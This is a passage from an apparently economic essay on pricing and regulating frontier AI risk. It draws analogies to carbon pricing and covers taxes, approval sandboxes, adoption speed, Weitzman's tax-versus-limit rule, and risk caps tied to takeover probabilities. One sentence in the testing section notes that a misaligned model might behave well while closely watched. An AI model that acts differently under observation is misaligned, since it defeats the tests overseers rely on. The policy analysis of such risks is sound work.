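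Estimates also change when researchers add a kind of damage that others left out. Good Morning America (2026) reports that researchers at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography raised one estimate by 91%, to $97.20 a tonne, by including harm to the ocean. Estimates also depend on the period over which damage is counted. Burke, Zahid and Diffenbaugh (2026) estimate that a tonne emitted in 1990 had done $180 of damage by 2020 and will do another $1,840 (range $500 to $5,700) by 2100.

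Moore and colleagues analysed which choices explain the variation between published estimates. Discounting accounts for 25% of the explained variation, the choice of model and uncertainty about models for 24%, and whether warming does lasting damage to economic growth for 13%. They also surveyed the researchers who had published these estimates, who on average thought the literature gave about $60 a tonne but put their own best estimate at $142. Reweighting the literature to match experts' views on modelling and discounting gave a mean of $283, with a 90% range of $32 to $874.

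### False precision

The economist Robert Pindyck thinks such numbers do more harm than good. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015), he argues that the models behind them give an illusion of knowledge. Modellers freely choose inputs such as the discount rate, and those choices hugely affect the results. Pindyck says they also invent the equation that converts warming into economic loss, because neither theory nor data determines it. The models provide no information about the chance or cost of a climate catastrophe, even though he considers that risk the main reason for strict policy.

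Pindyck's complaint that a modeller can get almost any result applies to the worked estimate. Lowering the middle case's added probability to one in 10 million and raising its benefits to $44 billion a year turns the $26.5 billion charge into a subsidy of $11 billion. Both values are within the ranges in the table.

A common defence is to give each uncertain input a probability distribution and simulate the results. Pindyck answers that nobody knows the right distributions either. He tried three plausible distributions for future warming, all with the same mean and variance, and they implied very different payments to avoid it. Similarly, the coin tosses and lognormal factors above have the same centre and standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, but the average is 129 times the central value for the coin tosses and about 2,800 times for the lognormal factors.

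The structure of the equations can matter even more than the inputs. In Growiec and Prettner's baseline, where AI raises growth to 30% a year, society should develop transformative AI only if a single, immediate extinction risk is below 0.28%. If the risk instead continues over time and rises with consumption, society should never develop it. The worked estimate assumes one added probability and one loss, and varying those inputs would not show how a different structure would change the result.

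Defenders of climate models reply that every model is a simplification and that the alternative, expert opinion, rests on an unstated model. Pindyck accepts that models help people reason consistently, but he would rely openly on expert judgement, perhaps with simple models that readers can understand. An estimate for AI with five visible inputs meets that standard of openness because a reader who rejects one of them can replace it and quickly redo the arithmetic, although the inputs are still arbitrary.

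The treatment of future people, the choice of model, missing kinds of damage, and a long upper tail therefore widen the range of estimates for both carbon and AI. But the carbon estimates start from a physical relationship between emissions and warming, and the dispute over economic damage draws on observations. Bilal and Känzig could test their approach on records going back to 1860, whereas nobody has a record of how often one more training run causes a catastrophe.

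The sign of the estimate is also more certain for carbon. The 90% range from Moore and colleagues is entirely positive, while plausible inputs for an AI model can lead to either a charge or a subsidy. The largest source of disagreement about carbon is the discount rate, which a government can set for all its agencies. For AI, the largest source in the middle case is the added probability of catastrophe. A government could choose an official value for that too, but the probability is a factual matter, so the official value could be wrong.

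## Setting policy when the estimate is this uncertain

A government that wanted to charge for a training run would find defensible estimates ranging from below zero to trillions of dollars. It could still charge only for the harms it can measure, such as fraud losses. People have long disagreed about whether a partial price like this is better than none.

Supporters of charging for only the measured harms argue that charging nothing treats every harm as zero, which is usually further from the truth. There is no general reason to expect the unmeasured effects to cancel the measured ones. If the unmeasured effects are equally likely to be good or bad, the measured part is the best guess at the total, and regulators can add more harms as they learn to measure them.

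Critics reply that the unmeasured effects still happen and may be much larger than the measured ones. Records also capture harms better than benefits, because a fraud shows up on the victim's bank statement, but there is no record of a fraud that better software prevented. Officials may also stop looking for the omitted effects once they have an estimate.

Suppose a release would earn its developer $3 million and do $5 million of measured harm. It would also have an unmeasured effect on other people, equally likely to be a gain or a loss of $20 million. Without a charge, the developer releases the model and society loses $2 million on average. A $5 million charge stops the release and avoids that loss. But if regulators could find out whether the unmeasured effect was good or bad, they could allow only the good releases. Society would then gain $9 million on average, a much larger improvement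 than the charge alone provides.

The critics' case is strongest when a charge increases the unmeasured part of the external cost. A charge for misuse, such as fraud and hacking, falls mainly on public release. A developer could avoid it by keeping its model in-house and moving computing power from customers to capability research, which in Gan's model raises the risk of catastrophe. The charge is therefore reasonable only if it does not push developers towards more dangerous activities that carry no charge.

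### Taxing harm before or after a release

Another way to avoid forecasting harm is to bill the developer after the harm occurs. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) compares this with a tax on expected harm, paid in advance. The model has one developer and two periods. Each person who uses the AI imposes an uncertain harm on everyone, and the developer bears only a small share of it. The developer can release the AI to everyone at once, or test it on a smaller group and decide later whether to release it to everyone.

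Suppose a release would earn the developer $10 billion and benefit nobody else. The regulator estimates a 10% chance that the release would cause $200 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $20 billion. The developer puts the chance at 2%.

Under a tax on realised harm, the developer expects to pay 2% of $200 billion, or $4 billion, so it releases the AI. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this tax works perfectly if everyone agrees about the risk and the developer can pay any bill. Neither condition is likely to hold. As with court awards, a developer can't lose more than it is worth, so the tax could be too weak to prevent the release even if the developer accepted the regulator's estimate of 10%.

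A tax on expected harm would charge the developer $20 billion before the release, which would stop the release whatever the developer believes. But the regulator has to estimate the harm, and an optimistic developer would still test on too many people, because it expects the tests to go well and so overrates their value. To correct this, the tax would have to depend on what the developer believes, and the developer could then lower it by pretending to be pessimistic.

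Guerreiro and colleagues therefore prefer an approval process to taxes. First, the regulator either approves the AI or limits it to a test group of a set size. After seeing the test results, it approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the AI. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority set up a similar system in 2015, a "regulatory sandbox" in which firms try new products on a limited number of customers. More than 50 other financial regulators have done the same.

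Suppose the test group in the example is 1% of users and accounts for 1% of the gains and harms. The test then loses $0.1 billion on average. If it reveals for certain whether the AI is harmful, there is a 90% chance that the regulator can approve a release worth $10 billion.

| Policy | Average result for society |
|---|---|
| Release without a test | −$10 billion |
| Ban | $0 |
| Test that catches every harmful AI, then decide | $8.9 billion |
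| Test that catches half of harmful AIs, then decide | −$0.1 billion |

The last test is worthless because the regulator should refuse to release the AI even if it passes. An AI that passes still has a 5.3% chance of being harmful, so its expected harm is $10.5 billion, slightly more than the release would earn. Small tests of frontier models could easily be this weak. A few thousand ordinary users may include no skilled attacker, and a misaligned model might behave well while people are watching it closely.

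Approval has one advantage over a tax when estimates are poor. The regulator needs to know only whether the expected harm exceeds $10 billion, so estimates of $20 billion and $20 trillion lead to the same decision.

The two-step rule gives the best possible outcome in this model partly because the model assumes the AI already exists. In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) also let the developer choose how far to go beyond existing technology, and found that testing and approval did not ensure the right choice. A rule about releases may therefore fail to correct a decision to train a dangerous AI. The model also assumes that a developer can withdraw an AI after a bad test, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights.

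### When harm cannot be undone

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how fast an economy should adopt a technology that makes output grow faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some industries that have adopted it won't be able to abandon it. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will come, but each year without one makes it less likely that one ever will.

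In one example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the technology then cannot stop using it and suffer yearly damage of one to five times their output. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a disaster is still to come falls to 8.4% after 20 years without one and 3.3% after 40. The best plan is to start with the industries where a disaster would do least damage and add others as confidence grows. If the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years.

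If the technology raises growth to 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for more delay because a more powerful technology does more damage, which makes being stuck with it worse. The gains also last long enough that waiting a few years for them matters little. This holds only when the damage from a disaster exceeds the technology's output. In industries where the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

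The figures of 40 and 60 years are not forecasts for AI. They depend heavily on the assumption that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how few industries use the technology. If people learn mainly by using it, some early adoption is valuable, and they learn much less by waiting. The general argument is stronger than the numbers. When a mistake is permanent and people learn more over time, even a risk-neutral regulator should go slower.

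Companies adopt too quickly in this model because they ignore part of the damage. The tax that corrects this for one industry is

**yearly tax = chance that a disaster arrives this year × chance of being stuck × discounted damage that the company ignores**

In the first year, the two chances are 1% (20% × 5%) and 50%. Suppose the company ignores yearly damage worth twice its output. If the discount rate is 4% and growth is 2.6%, the present value of the damage is the yearly damage divided by the difference of 1.4 percentage points, or about 143 times output. Multiplying this by the two chances gives a tax of 71% of the company's output. If growth is 3.8%, the difference is only 0.2 points and the tax is five times output, which amounts to a ban.

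The right tax varies between industries, and a uniform one may fail completely. Suppose a social media company would gain $3 billion from AI and do $10 billion of expected damage to others, while a hospital group would gain $2 billion and do $1 billion of damage. A uniform tax must exceed $3 billion to stop the social media company, but any tax above $2 billion also stops the hospital group. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that a uniform tax can produce the best result only if the industries that do the most damage to society also suffer the most damage themselves. Otherwise, regulators can do better by banning the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen, and better still by combining the ban with a tax.

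### A tax or a limit

If regulators knew everything, a tax and a limit would be interchangeable, because for any limit on training, some tax would make developers choose the same amount. Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* that the choice matters when regulators don't know what it costs companies to comply. A tax fixes what companies pay for each unit and leaves the amount of activity uncertain, while a limit does the opposite. His example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price for flights would be a mistake because too few aircraft might turn up, which would be disastrous.

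His rule compares two slopes:

**advantage of a tax over a limit = σ² × (*c* − *b*) ÷ (2 × *c*²)**

Here *b* is how much the harm from one more unit rises with each unit, *c* is how much the developers' gain from one more unit falls, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about those gains. A limit is better when *b* is larger than *c*.

Suppose regulators expect each training run in a year to bring developers $2 million less than the one before, and the tenth to bring them $80 million and do $80 million of harm. They can either allow ten runs or tax each run $80 million. The gain from every run turns out to be $10 million higher or lower than expected, with equal probability. Under the tax, developers carry out 15 runs if gains are higher and 5 if they are lower.

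| | Harm rises by $8 million with each run | Harm rises by $0.5 million with each run |
|---|---|---|
| Best number of runs, if gains are high or low | 11 or 9 | 14 or 6 |
| Runs under the limit | 10 | 10 |
| Runs under the tax | 15 or 5 | 15 or 5 |
| Average loss from the limit | $5 million | $20 million |
| Average loss from the tax | $80 million | $1.25 million |

The losses are measured against the best number of runs, assuming that runs are divisible. The limit is better by $75 million when harm is steep, and the tax is better by $18.75 million when harm is nearly flat, exactly as the formula predicts.

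One more tonne of carbon does nearly the same damage as the last, which favours a price over a limit. Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, found that a price on greenhouse gases would bring several times the net benefit of a limit. AI probably needs both a price and a limit. Fraud is likely to grow roughly in line with use, which favours a charge on use. The risk of losing control of AI may rise steeply with capability, as it does in Gan's scenario, and that favours a limit on capability.

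Compute is a harder case because Weitzman's rule assumes that the harm from each extra unit rises as developers use more, and in the same scenario it falls. Weitzman notes that without such assumptions, there may be no price at which companies choose the amount regulators want. A limit can still set that amount directly.

In *Price vs Quantity*, Bourany (2023) summarizes Weitzman's model and points out that uncertainty about the harm doesn't affect the choice between a tax and a limit, as long as errors about harm are unrelated to errors about companies' gains. If regulators underestimate the danger, they will set the tax too low and the limit too high, and the expected loss is the same under either policy. The huge range of damage estimates is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer a limit, because the case for a limit depends on how steeply the harm rises.

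Countries that regulate separately can also apply the rule. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) finds that each government's best choice still depends on its own two slopes, even when pollution crosses borders, as long as the uncertainties in different places are independent.

### Setting a target first

A government can also choose an acceptable level of danger and then set policy to meet it. Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, recommended this for pollution because they thought the right Pigouvian tax was usually unknowable. Even a perfect measurement of today's damage would not be enough, because regulators would need to estimate the damage that would remain after sensible controls were in place. If a factory does 50 cents of damage per unit now but would do 20 cents after installing sensible smoke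 controls, the correct tax is 20 cents.

Baumol and Oates proposed that a community choose a standard, such as a minimum level of oxygen in a river, and charge polluters for their waste. If the river stays too dirty, the community raises the charge. Factories that can cut pollution cheaply then cut the most, which meets the standard at the lowest total cost. In one case they cite, a uniform charge would have cost about half as much as direct controls.

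Baumol and Oates's method depends on measuring the result and adjusting the charge. This can work for a river, which inspectors can test every week, but no instrument measures the monthly risk of losing control of AI. If the charge is too low, people might not survive to raise it. Baumol and Oates would use such standards sparingly, where the harm is clearly large and feasible cuts would reduce it a lot.

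The AI Futures Project has proposed a cap on the risk each frontier developer may create. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk from each company's planned work, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. The proposal gives 1% existential risk per company per month as an example of a maximum.

That figure comes from the group's example of what such limits might achieve, in which the chance of takeover is 40%, equivalent to a cumulative hazard of 0.51. Divided evenly among three companies over 18 months, this is 0.95% a month for each company. If the slowdown stretched development to 30 months, each company could add only 0.57% a month for the total to stay the same.

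The group calls its threshold, a risk of 1% a month, "enormously high". American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group's threshold is about 14,000 times as high per hour, for a far worse outcome. The group based the threshold on what it thinks is achievable in a race, and does not claim that such a risk is acceptable.

The limit would also be only as reliable as the assessors' estimates. If three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 5%, the average is 1.9% and the company must slow down. Without the highest estimate, the average is 0.35% and the company may carry on. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors for low estimates, and warns that a government could use the subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked. It also notes that a monthly limit gives companies little reason to invest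 in safety research that pays off years later.

### Whether a ceiling and a deadline can both hold

Meeting a ceiling on risk may take years, but fear of a rival limits how long a government will wait. Gan tests whether a regulator can promise both a risk ceiling of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies and a delay of no more than a year.

Without any safety research, the danger from the final AI model in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times the ceiling. Meeting the ceiling means halving that danger about 5.8 times. If developers put all their compute into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so they need at least 17 months. They have 30 months, counting the 18 months of full-speed development and the year of delay.

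Nobody knows how productive safety research is. If it were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings would take more than 30 months and developers could not keep both promises under any plan. At 69% or more, they could keep both by first spending a year on safety research alone. Their compute would grow in the meantime, so they could then repeat the original development path with one-eighth of it and put the rest into safety. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results don't settle whether they could keep both.

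A monthly ceiling also protects less than it seems to. If the industry stayed exactly at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months, the total probability of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly more than the 75% at full speed. Gan's plans do much better because their risk is far below the ceiling in most months. A cap on cumulative hazard would limit the total probability directly.

Existing voluntary commitments do not limit the speed of AI development. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties. In a companion paper, Gan argues that the accord would not slow the race because each company would still gain as much from speeding up. Even if every laboratory had to put 25% of its compute into safety research, the probability of catastrophe would fall only from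 75% to 54%. If they also coordinated their speed, the probability would fall to 4%.

### The price a limit implies

A government that sets a limit still puts a price on harm. If it requires companies to spend $100 to prevent one more tonne of emissions, it is acting as if that tonne does at least $100 of damage.

Since 2009, Britain has based its official carbon values on the cost of the measures needed to meet its climate targets, instead of on an estimate of damage. The values it adopted in 2021 put a tonne emitted in 2020 at £241, with a range of 50% either side. This was about $310 at the time, compared with EPA's later damage estimate of $190. The British figure is useful for choosing between ways to meet the targets, but it can't show whether the targets are right, because stricter targets would produce a higher value.

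The same calculation works for Gan's ceiling. Gan measures the cost as the value of AI services that customers lose over five years. If safety research is as productive as assumed, the cheapest plan considered costs 4.1% of the services' total value over that period and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. The more cautious plan, with a full year of safety research and all spare compute devoted to safety afterwards, costs 13% and lowers the probability to 2%. If the services would be worth $10 trillion, the first plan would cost $410 billion and the second $1.3 trillion.

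| Step | Cost to customers | Fall in probability | Implied price of a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed to the cheapest plan | $410 billion | 67 percentage points | $0.6 million |
| Cheapest plan to the more cautious one | $890 billion | 6 percentage points | $15 million |

If the catastrophe killed everyone, a one-in-a-million chance of it would cost $82 billion at the US value of a statistical life. That is more than 5,000 times the price in the last row. Even if only one such catastrophe in a thousand led to extinction, the extra caution would still be worth its price. A government that stopped at the cheapest plan would need another reason for doing so, such as doubt about Gan's scenario.

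Laws that define a catastrophe also imply a value per casualty. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If the two harms are equally serious, each casualty is valued at $20 million, although legislators probably just chose round numbers. That is more than the $14.2 million the Department of Transportation uses for a death, even though the 50 casualties can include serious injuries.

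These thresholds define how bad an event must be to count, but they don't limit how likely it may be, so they don't by themselves set a dollar value on reducing risk. Suppose a regulator also capped the yearly chance of such an incident at one in 1,000, and a developer had to spend $50 million a year to reduce it from two in 1,000. The rule would then imply that preventing one incident is worth $50 billion. That is too strict for an incident that causes only $1 billion in harm, but it could be far too lenient if most of the danger comes from much larger incidents.
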